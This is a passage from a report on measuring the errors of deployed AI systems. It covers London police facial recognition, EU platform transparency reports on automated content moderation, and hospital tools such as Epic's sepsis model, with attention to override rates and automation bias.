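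Even a significant result would not show that the software was at fault. A false alert occurs when a passer-by looks like someone on the watchlist. If a large share of the faces on the list are Black, Black passers-by have more people to be mistaken for, even if the software is equally accurate for every group. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, recommends that forces routinely test for bias, including bias from the make-up of a watchlist.

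The National Physical Laboratory, a government research institute, tested the software for the force and found it accurate and balanced by ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the force uses. This controlled test is the best evidence about the software, and better than ten false alerts, which are subject to chance. But it does not cover where the force uses the system or whom it puts on the watchlist. The annual report attributes imbalances in alerts to where the system was deployed. If location also explains the imbalance in false alerts, the software may be fair, but the force's choices would still expose Black Londoners to more mistakes.

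To settle the question, the force would need to publish the ethnicity of each person wrongly flagged, along with estimates of the ethnic mix of the crowd and the watchlist. It would also need more false alerts. About 50 would be enough to distinguish reliably between a true share of 60% and one of 40%, but at the 2026 pace London would take a little over two years to produce that many. Pooling figures from several forces would be quicker. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) has nearly the same columns as the London record, but it omits the threshold. Two forces' error rates may not be comparable without the threshold and the name of the software.

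### Missed matches

A missed match occurs when someone on the watchlist walks past and the system does not react. The London figures do not count missed matches, and ordinary deployments cannot produce a count, because officers do not know that the person was there and the system has already deleted the data that might have revealed it. The deletion protects the privacy of everyone else in the street.

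The false-alert rate is hard to interpret because raising the threshold for a match reduces false alerts but also makes the system miss more people on the watchlist. A low rate may therefore mean that the system is accurate, or only that the threshold is high. On 5 August 2026, cameras in Leytonstone scanned 1,699 faces in about four hours, and the system produced no alerts. Possibly nobody on the watchlist walked past, but the system may also have missed someone.

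A force can estimate its missed matches with a staged test. It adds photographs of volunteers to a watchlist, asks the volunteers to walk past the cameras among the ordinary crowd, and counts how many the system misses. The test would probably underestimate missed matches somewhat, since volunteers have no reason to hide their faces.

Any organisation that checks only the cases its AI system flags has the same problem. A benefits office that investigates only the claims its software marks as suspicious will learn how many of those were honest, but not how many fraudulent claims the software missed.

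### What alerts lead to

Big Brother Watch (2025), a British civil liberties group, pointed out that most of the people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. The figures are consistent with that, since 1,115 of the 2,077 alerts did not lead to an arrest. Only ten of those alerts were false, and many of the others probably involved people whom officers wanted to check on. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, for example, police stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found that three had breached their conditions.

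Big Brother Watch is concerned about such checks because the Metropolitan Police justifies scanning millions of people by the need to find serious criminals. The force regards the checks as part of the system's value. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) describes a registered sex offender whom the cameras picked out in Lewisham. Officers found that he was using a browser that hid his history, in breach of a court order, and he went to prison. The force also notes that more than a quarter of the year's arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls.

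Arrests rose to 52% of alerts in 2026, so the group's point about the majority no longer holds. Another 1,051 alerts, or 37%, ended in "no action". The record does not show whether officers checked these people and let them go, decided that a stop was unjustified, or lost them in the crowd. Separate counts for these would show how often officers overrule the system. The closest available figures cover the ten false alerts in the annual report. Officers did not stop four of the people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes, so they caught at most four of the ten mistakes before making a stop.

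The force emphasises that no false alert has ever led to an arrest, which is important, but false alerts can cause other harms. In February 2024 the system wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson, a community worker who campaigns against knife crime, near London Bridge. The South East Londoner reported that officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he showed them several identity documents. A stop like his would look the same in the deployment record as one that lasted a minute.

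Thompson and Big Brother Watch sought judicial review of the force's policy, and the force won in April 2026. The force says the court found that the policy complies with human rights law and contains clear and effective safeguards. The ruling did not resolve the uncertainty about error rates. The force has since expanded its use of the cameras. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reported plans for the West End and Soho, which critics said were "rushing ahead" of regulation.

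A trial by another force shows why a low false-alert rate is not enough. The British Transport Police, which polices the railways, spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces in London. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. The false-alert rate per face was slightly lower than the Metropolitan Police's. But at the Metropolitan Police's 2026 arrest rate, the same number of scans would have led to about 160 arrests. The difference could be due to the watchlist, the stations or how officers responded to alerts.

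The rail trial's cost was also published, so readers can judge whether it was worth the money. Garbett (2026) complains in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that the Metropolitan Police does not disclose what its deployments cost.

The force offers one measure of benefit, from Croydon, where it mounted fixed cameras on lampposts from October 2025 to March 2026. It scanned more than 470,000 people and made 173 arrests, with one false alert. Crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same months a year earlier. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the cameras reduced crime, because crime may also have fallen in similar places without them.

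### Searches after the event

Police also use facial recognition after a crime, which they call retrospective facial recognition. An investigator gets a picture of an unknown person from a security camera, a mobile phone or a member of the public, and the software compares it with photographs of people the police have previously held in custody. A member of staff reviews any suggested match.

The Metropolitan Police website lists a policy, a legal justification and impact assessments for these searches, but no annual report or record of searches like the ones it lists for live scanning. The documents explain how the system is supposed to work, but not how many searches the force runs, how many produce a suggested match, how often staff reject a match, or how many lead to the arrest of the wrong person.

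Live scanning has attracted more public attention than retrospective searches, perhaps because people can see the van and the signs. But mistakes in retrospective searches may be harder to discover. An officer can often discover a wrong live alert within minutes by speaking to the person, while a wrong match from a photograph may become a lead in an investigation without the person knowing about the search.

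Most of the missing figures would be easy to collect. Each search starts with a deliberate request, so a force could log the request, the suggested matches and the reviewer's decision. It could later add whether the investigation confirmed the identification. (The EU AI Act requires police forces to submit annual reports on their use of such searches, though to regulators and not directly to the public.)

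### What an outside audit adds

The ICO has audited several forces' use of facial recognition, including retrospective searches. Its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) explains that the ICO examined these searches at Leicestershire Police, which was not using live scanning at the time. Auditors can therefore examine a use of AI for which the public has few or no figures.

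They can also examine how a force manages the system. Biometric Update reported that the ICO's recommendations to one force included giving data protection staff technical training and documenting how the force searches the Police National Database, which holds records that forces share. A table of alerts and arrests would not have shown either problem.

The ICO audited five police forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the regulator wants forces to check that their systems are accurate and to reduce the risk of bias. The total number of recommendations does not give the public an error rate. It also does not show how serious the problems were, because it combines recommendations on legal compliance with advice on good practice.

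Essex Police itself identified possible risks to accuracy and fairness in its live scanning, and paused it before the ICO's audit. The ICO then worked with the force on those risks. A public record would show only that deployments had stopped, but an auditor can check whether a force has fixed the problem before it starts scanning again.

London's police also face some oversight from the mayor's office, whose representatives observe the force's internal board on facial recognition. In an April 2026 letter, Comer-Schwartz, the deputy mayor for policing, wrote that the office was satisfied with the force's controls and had asked the national government for common standards on testing reliability and bias. Such standards would make it easier to compare results from London, Manchester and Essex.

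Auditors still depend on what a police force records. A member of the public asked the Metropolitan Police how it had decided not to use live facial recognition at a march in central London. The force replied that its policy does not require it to record such decisions, so neither auditors nor the public can count how often its safeguards have led it not to use the technology.

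## Platform transparency reports on automated content moderation

Social media companies use software to find and remove posts that break the law or the company's own rules, which is known as content moderation. They are deployers of this software, although many also built it. In the EU, they have to publish how much of this work they automate and how accurate the software is. They can also count how many of their decisions they later reversed, because people whose videos are removed can usually see that they have gone and complain. Police forces that use facial recognition cameras mostly lack this kind of evidence.

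### From government requests to automated removals

The first platform transparency reports covered government requests and had little to do with AI. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) traces them to 2010, when Google disclosed that it had received more than 1,200 government requests to remove content or hand over information. Six companies published such reports in 2012, and more than 60 did in 2015, after Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance. Also in 2015, the online marketplace Etsy became the first platform to report how it enforced its own rules. On some platforms, software now makes most of the decisions covered by reports of this second kind.

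While transparency reports were voluntary, each company chose what to count and how. Outsiders rarely had enough access to check the results, and Zornetta (2026) notes that critics have long seen the reports as public relations. Few companies started publishing them after 2021. By then the EU was preparing the Digital Services Act (DSA), which made reporting a legal duty.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

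Most small companies are exempt from these reporting duties. Other online services must report once a year, and very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months.

Each time a platform restricts a post or an account for breaking the law or its own terms, it has to produce a statement of reasons that gives the grounds for the decision and indicates whether the platform used automation. Platforms send these statements to a public database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. Readers can count the decisions but cannot check whether a particular one was right, because the statements do not identify the user or the post.

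The periodic report gives totals. A template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) asks how many measures the platform took solely by automated means and how many without any automation. It also asks for three indicators of how well the software works:

- **Precision** is the share of the items it removed that really broke the rules.
- **Recall** is the share of all rule-breaking items that it removed.
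- **Accuracy** is the share of all its decisions, whether to remove an item or leave it up, that were right.

Very large platforms have to report these indicators separately for each of the EU's 24 official languages, and every platform has to explain how it calculated them.

The platform reports how many complaints it received, how many of the disputed decisions it upheld or reversed, and the median time it took to decide the complaints. It gives similar figures for disputes that users took to an out-of-court settlement body, an outside organisation that can review a platform's decision. The template's section on automation has no field for how often moderators rejected the software's suggestion, so a platform does not have to count this.

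Platforms had to start collecting data for the template on 1 July 2025, and the first reports were due by the end of February 2026. The reports must be machine-readable. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), for example, consists of 11 data files, including one for appeals and one for automation. A company may correct a report, but it must label the new version and keep every version online for at least five years.

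### TikTok's figures

TikTok published its first report in the new format on 27 February 2026. It removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Global Dating Insights reported that TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review and later checks found 97.6% of these automated decisions correct.

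The stated error rate is therefore 2.4%, which is the share of automated removals that the checks found to be wrong. It does not cover harmful posts that the software left up. If both percentages apply to all 112 million removals, TikTok's software wrongly removed about 2.5 million items in six months.

The total is hard to compare with the roughly 27.8 million removals that TikTok (2025) reported for the first half of 2025, because that figure left out comments, which the company first counted in the next report. The fourfold rise therefore doesn't show that users broke the rules four times as often. The report for the first half of 2026 is a better comparison. In that period, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% by automated systems alone, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). It had 3,738 human moderators for the region, 41% fewer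 than in October 2024.

TikTok's recall, the share of violating content that its software catches, may be lower than it appears. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, give it as 93.8%, the same as the share of violating content that the software handled without review. The match suggests that TikTok counted only the violations that its software or staff eventually found. If so, a harmful video that nobody noticed would not count as a miss.

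The precision figure depends on which decisions TikTok checked. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out that the DSA does not define accuracy. All three work at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They explain that a platform could ask reviewers to re-examine a sample of its removals, which is expensive but covers decisions that nobody contested. It could also treat every removal as correct unless a user successfully appealed, which costs almost nothing but would let the platform improve its score by rejecting more complaints. A platform could even describe its accuracy in words, without giving outsiders anything to test.

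### Why reversals are a floor on errors

Complaints and reversals are common enough to be useful evidence. In the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). These totals combine many platforms, so they cannot be used to test the error rate of TikTok or any other single company.

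Suppose a platform's software removes 10 million posts in six months. Users appeal 2% of the removals, or 200,000, and the platform accepts 30% of the appeals. It restores 60,000 posts, which is 0.6% of the posts it removed.

If those reversals were right, at least 60,000 removals were wrong. There could be many more mistakes among the 9.8 million removals that nobody contested, and some among the 140,000 appeals that the platform rejected. If 1% of the uncontested removals were wrong, the platform would have made at least 158,000 mistakes, or about 1.6% of removals. If 5% were wrong, it would have made at least 550,000, or 5.5%. In both cases, the platform would report the same 60,000 reversals and, if it counted only reversals as mistakes, the same accuracy of 99.4%.

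Applying the 30% to all removals would likely overstate the error rate. People are more likely to appeal when they think the platform got it wrong, so contested removals probably have a higher error rate than the rest.

A low number of reversals may also mean that appealing is difficult. The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta failed to give users a proper way to challenge moderation decisions, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. A platform that made appeals harder would receive fewer of them and reverse fewer decisions, even if its software made as many mistakes.

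The minimum number of wrongful removals is lower if some reversals did not correct a mistake. A platform may restore a post because the user supplied new evidence, because the rules changed or as a gesture of goodwill. Agarwal and colleagues allow for this. If a platform reverses R removals, and a share ε of those reversals did not correct mistakes, then at least (1 − ε) × R removals were wrongful. If 10% of the 60,000 reversals did not correct mistakes, the minimum would fall to 54,000.

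The reversals must also come from the same group of removals they are divided by. Users have six months to complain, so a platform may make a decision in one reporting period and reverse it in the next. To calculate a reliable floor, it would have to track each group of removals until the time for complaints had passed. It could publish a partial count earlier, since later reversals can only raise the floor.

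A floor on the error rate can show that a platform has broken a promise, though not that it is accurate. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a platform that promises to keep wrongful removals below 3%, then removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those decisions. It has missed its target if at least 64% of the reversals corrected real mistakes. The DSA does not require platforms to set such a target, so there is usually nothing to compare the floor with. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to publish one. They accept that a company could choose a target it was sure to meet, so they suggest requiring it to publish the one it uses internally.

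User reports can set a similar minimum for the number of violations a platform missed, whereas the London police cannot count their misses. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and later takes down another 140,000 that it had missed until users reported them. Its recall is then at most about 88%, even if all million removals were correct. This limit holds only if the million includes all the rule-breaking posts that the platform's various systems removed, and if the 140,000 broke the rules when the platform first left them up.

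### Comparing the reports with the database

The database and the reports should describe the same decisions, so researchers can check one against the other. Trujillo and colleagues collected all 630 million statements of reasons that eight large platforms submitted for the second half of 2025 and compared them with the platforms' reports. The table shows how many actions each platform took on its own initiative to enforce its terms, and the indicators in its report.

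| Platform | Actions in report (millions) | Actions in database (millions) | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.81 | 183.87 | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 55.92 | 53.09 | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 4.01 | 0.15 | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 184.34 | 168.57 | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 19.79 | 0.69 | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 258.69 | 169.18 | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
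| X | 20.87 | None | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (user content) | 29.95 | 0.17 | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube (adverts) | 48.25 | 48.98 | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

The platforms' reports and the database agree to within 10% for Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and YouTube's adverts. TikTok's report contains 53% more actions than the database, and YouTube's report contains about 176 times as many for user content. Trujillo and colleagues caution that these gaps do not show which figure is right. Platforms may have made errors, or counted actions or interpreted the rules differently. The comparison also cannot detect decisions that a platform left out of both sources.

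The two sources also differ on automation. Facebook and Instagram reported that they automated a great deal of their moderation, but they marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) described the same kind of contradiction in earlier data. X labelled nearly all its statements as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X had acted on the same day that users posted the content. The database therefore probably misstates how much of its moderation X automates.

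Some information is missing or too vague to use. Pinterest gave the type of content as "other" in all its statements, and Facebook did so in about three-quarters. Only Facebook and Instagram reported accuracy for all 24 languages, while TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube broke their figures down by country. Figures by country can hide poor performance in a minority language. Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of content. Some statements also arrived late, with a median delay of 31 days for X and nearly 18 for TikTok.

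Earlier research found similar weaknesses. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined the same number of platforms over the database's first 100 days, a total of 353 million statements. All the platforms met the legal requirements, but most left out important optional details, and a significant part of the data was inconsistent. *Automated Transparency* (2024) concluded that the database's structure gave platforms a lot of discretion over what they disclosed. The new template removed some of that discretion, but the 2026 results show that many of the problems remain.

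### Figures that look comparable

Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% and TikTok 91.8%, but the difference probably reflects which posts each company counted and does not show whose software is better. Facebook's software missed almost half of the rule-breaking content, according to the company's recall figure. Its accuracy can still round to 100% if harmless posts that the software correctly left alone make up at least 99% of the total. If TikTok's three indicators all describe the same set of content, such posts make up only about 1% of its total.

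YouTube's recall figures are even harder to interpret, because they imply that its software misses nearly all rule-breaking user content but almost no rule-breaking adverts. A gap that large is more likely to come from different definitions than from a real difference in performance. In *From Reports to Reality* (2025), Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn checked Instagram's reports against its database entries, its risk assessment and an independent audit. They also found that platforms use labels such as "automation overturn rate", "specific accuracy" and "error rate" for measures that are not equivalent, as Agarwal and colleagues note.

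Even reported user numbers can be unreliable. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. Google, which owns YouTube, attributed possible overcounting to limits on tracking people across devices. Any per-user rate calculated from that figure, such as removals per user, would be far too low.

A shared file format has helped researchers find these problems. The template uses the same categories as the database, so researchers can compare millions of decisions by computer. Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check each report before publication, which would catch mistakes such as a wrong language code. They also want the Commission to define terms such as "partially automated" more precisely, because software would not detect that two companies use the same word differently. A definition of accuracy would also help, or at least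 a rule on which posts to include when calculating it.

### Outside checks

Very large platforms also need an independent audit every year. KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* (2026) found that audit results were steadily improving but content moderation and transparency reporting remained difficult. An auditor with access to a platform's records could find out why its report and its database entries disagree, which researchers cannot do from the published data alone. The Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta did not give researchers adequate access even to public data.

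The out-of-court settlement bodies provide another check, because their reviewers do not work for the platform. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Only the most determined users are likely to take a dispute that far, so this figure should not be read as the error rate for all moderation decisions.

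A high rate of overturned decisions can also have a procedural cause. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned the platform's decision in more than three-quarters of its rulings, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. But that total includes cases in which the centre ruled for the user without seeing the disputed content because the platform did not send it. The centre would need to count those cases separately to show how often its reviewers disagreed with a platform.

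### Extending the model to AI developers and deployers

Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, should publish similar reports. Like social media reports, these would put information in one place, organise it clearly and give readers the context they need. To correct common weaknesses in social media reports, someone other than the company would decide what the report contains, all companies would use the same format, and each would explain how it calculated its figures. A company that declined to answer a question would still list it in the report and, where possible, explain why it had not answered.

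The proposed report has 100 indicators, covering how a company built its model, what the model can do and how people use it. Bommasani and colleagues looked for examples among ten major developers and found that, for 82 of the indicators, at least one company disclosed information. None disclosed information on the other 18, which included several on usage and impact. Of the 100 indicators, 57 did not appear in any of the six government policies they examined.

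One proposal is to check a random sample of uses, as social media companies do with posts, to measure misuse that a developer's own systems overlook. For urgent problems, the proposed model is the US Food and Drug Administration's database of suspected side effects and medication errors, which holds more than 27 million reports. Doctors and patients can report to it at any time, whereas a company's periodic report might not appear for months.

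Deployers are in one respect better placed than developers to follow the platforms' example. Like a platform, an employer or a benefits office makes the decision, hears the complaint and can reverse the decision. The developer of the model usually cannot do these things.

Small deployers might handle too few appeals to report meaningful rates. A local council that automated 500 decisions a year, with the same rates of appeal and reversal as the platform in the example, would receive ten appeals and reverse three decisions. Publishing a record of each decision, as platforms do, would also be riskier for a small organisation, because neighbours or colleagues might recognise the person concerned.

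Reversals would often be a weaker guide to errors at other organisations than at platforms, since rejected job applicants, unlike people whose videos disappear, often cannot tell that software was involved. Restoring a video is also much easier than reopening a job that someone else has taken. Where staff review each output before acting on it, many of the software's mistakes will appear as overrides rather than reversals.

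## Hospitals: overrides, local testing and device reports

Hospital AI mostly gives advice, and a doctor or nurse decides whether to follow it. Hospitals rarely publish how often staff override the advice. But they have the patient records needed to check whether a product works as well for them as it did in the vendor's tests. A widely used program for predicting sepsis shows how much a product's results in a hospital can differ from the vendor's.

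### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and can quickly kill. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's records and published the results in 2021. According to NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood research institute, they examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases, giving it a sensitivity (the share of real cases caught) of 33%. Yet it produced alerts for 18% of patients. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, only 12% of those patients had sepsis,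 so staff would have had to assess eight people to find one case.

Epic had reported an "area under the curve" of 76–83%, while the Michigan team found 63%. This measure is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would achieve 50%.

The difference came largely from how each side defined sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic could therefore count the model as correct on cases that staff had already recognised. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored any score that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, considered Epic's definition too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients, though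 he did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis.

Results elsewhere differed from Michigan's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that figures from outside tests of the model ranged from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%. A hospital can find out where the model falls in that range for its own patients because it has their test results, treatment times and eventual diagnoses. Epic can do so only if the hospital shares those records.

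Epic released a second version in 2022, which it adjusts to each customer's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four large health systems that had adopted it. The old version kept running without alerting anyone, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. They set the alert threshold at each site to catch 60% of cases.

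| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Score at which the model caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version was better than the old one at all four sites. At the same sensitivity, only 7–14% of the patients flagged by the old version had sepsis. But more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

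The local differences remained large. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The last row of the table concerns patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without blood count results. The study excluded them because the model is unreliable in that hour without those results. If they count as missed cases, Michigan's sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42%. That figure depends on how quickly the hospital takes and processes blood samples, which Epic's own tests could not have shown.

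### How many hospitals test their models

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) uses a survey that the American Hospital Association carried out between April and October 2025. About 55% of hospitals responded, and the paper analyses 2,203 of them, weighting the results to be nationally representative. It found that 81% of hospitals used AI, with 77% using generative AI and 69% using predictive AI, which estimates risks such as sepsis or a missed appointment. The most common use was writing clinical notes from a recording of the consultation.

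Hospitals' use of generative AI built into the health record system nearly doubled, from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Richwine and colleagues describe the use of generative AI as more than double the 2024 rate, but the 2024 figure covered only built-in AI.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports the most recent figures, from the 2024 survey, on how many hospitals with predictive AI had tested it.

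| Check | Done for at least some models | Done for most or all models | Respondent did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring after introduction | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Hospitals are testing their models more thoroughly. In 2023, only 63% had checked most or all of them for accuracy, and 44% for bias.

The last column is perhaps the most worrying. Only about 3–5% of hospitals said that they had not done a particular check on any model, but far more did not know whether they had, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology, typically the chief information officer. A duty to report would at least require hospitals to find out.

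*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed the same survey but included hospitals whose predictive models were separate from the record system. With those hospitals included, 66% had used their own data to test most or all of their models for accuracy, and 53% had done so for bias. About a third did none of the three checks for most of their models.

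The hospitals described their own work in the survey. One that compared 200 alerts with patients' records could give the same answer as one that ran a study like Michigan's. The survey also asked only about testing predictive AI, which generative AI has since overtaken.

According to Chang and colleagues, hospitals test less if they are small, rural, independent or government-owned, or if they do not use the leading supplier of health records. Critical access hospitals, which have fewer than 25 beds and are far from any other hospital, also test less. These same groups use less predictive AI. In 2024, 86% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system used it, compared with 37% of independent ones.

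### What an override rate means

Clinicians were overriding computer alerts long before current AI systems existed. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, examined about 157,000 warnings that appeared when clinicians prescribed drugs. Clinicians overrode 53% of them. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of these overrides to be appropriate.

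Clinicians overrode about 77% of allergy warnings and 78% of warnings about patients with weak kidneys. The reviewers agreed with 92% of the allergy overrides but only 12% of the kidney overrides. Someone who saw only the override rates could wrongly conclude that clinicians handled both kinds of warning equally well.

The same problem arises with AI. Suppose a sepsis model produces 1,000 alerts, of which 200 are right, the same share as at MetroHealth. Staff who judged every alert correctly would override the 800 wrong ones, an override rate of 80%. The table shows how many mistakes staff could have made at three override rates.

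| Override rate | Right alerts dismissed | Wrong alerts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 150 to 200 | 0 to 50 |
| 80% | 0 to 200 | 0 to 200 |
| 10% | 0 to 100 | 700 to 800 |

Suppose an AI system gives hospital staff 1,000 alerts, of which 200 are right and 800 are wrong. If staff override 95% of them, they dismiss 950 alerts, including at least 150 right ones. If they override 10%, they accept 900 alerts, including at least 700 wrong ones. Even an override rate of 80%, which matches the share of wrong alerts, would prove little, because staff could have dismissed all 200 right alerts and accepted 200 wrong ones.

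A hospital that reports its override rate should therefore also report how often staff were right to accept or override alerts. It could take a random sample of accepted and overridden alerts and check later which patients had the condition. It could then report how many correct alerts staff accepted and how many they overrode, and the same two numbers for incorrect alerts.

The hospital would also have to say what it counts as one alert. MetroHealth's figure of 20% counts each patient once, from the first high score. But the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and only 5% of individual high scores at MetroHealth came within 12 hours before sepsis. A clinician who judged every alert correctly would override 80% of them if each patient counted once, and 95% if every high score counted. Some hospitals may silence repeat alerts for several hours, which would also change the count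 without making the model more accurate.

It is also hard to check which patients had sepsis. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken cultures and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt staff to do both, so it can look correct even if the patient did not have sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived. A hospital could reduce the problem by asking doctors to review the sampled cases without telling them whether there was an alert.

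### Deference to wrong advice

Low override rates are a particular concern because people tend to follow a computer's advice even when it is wrong (automation bias). In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82% to about 45%.

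Showing staff the reasons for a suggestion may not solve this. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure. Without help, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. A deliberately biased AI model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and images showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly reduce this drop.

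Both were experiments with made-up errors. Clinicians may take more care with real patients, or they may take less because they are busier and have usually seen the system give good advice many times.

Hospitals can test whether clinicians defer to AI by having them assess old cases, a few with wrong AI advice, and measuring how many of the errors they catch. This would be more informative than the override rate alone and would not put patients at risk.

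### Reports on medical devices

US hospitals already have to report some harm involving medical devices. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* calls hospitals "device user facilities", a category that also includes nursing homes and outpatient treatment centres. The rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) cover deaths and serious injuries that a device caused, or may have caused or contributed to.

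According to the section headed *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply to me?*, a hospital has ten working days to report a device-related death or serious injury. It must report a death to both the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. It must report a serious injury only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it does not know who made the device. It also sends the FDA an annual report.

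Manufacturers have to report malfunctions that could cause serious harm if they happened again, but hospitals do not. People outside the hospital may therefore never learn of a near miss unless someone reports it voluntarily. The rules also exclude software that is not a medical device, such as a scheduling or billing tool.

The resulting database, MAUDE, contains little information about AI. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues searched it for reports on 823 AI devices and found 943 from 2010 to 2023. More than 98% of these reports concerned fewer than five devices, and most involved either a machine that identifies microbes or an app that measures blood sugar. Those two products may not be unusually dangerous, since their makers may report more diligently or have more customers.

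None of the 943 reports recorded where the event happened, and 73% did not record whether the person reporting it was a health professional. The categories can also mislead. Two reports were filed as deaths, but there was no sign in either case that the device had played a part. In another case, a heart scan analysis wrongly reassured a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer traced the mistake to a human analyst, not the software.

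Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. Only 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. The other reports may have had nothing to do with AI, or the people who wrote them may not have known that AI was involved.

One of the devices was TruDi, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in about three years before its maker added AI, and at least 100 afterwards. Two patients who had strokes are suing and allege that the AI contributed to their injuries. TruDi's current owner says the reports show only that surgeons were using the device when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to the injuries. The rise in reports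 is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the device became more dangerous unless we also know how many operations it was used in. Hospitals could report that number and whether the AI feature was on.

Some errors cannot appear in individual reports. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. The estimate may have been reasonable, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong. A hospital would notice this only by comparing many predictions with what happened. If doctors find an AI tool useless and ignore it, there is also no injury or malfunction to report, but the hospital could detect the problem from a very high override rate.

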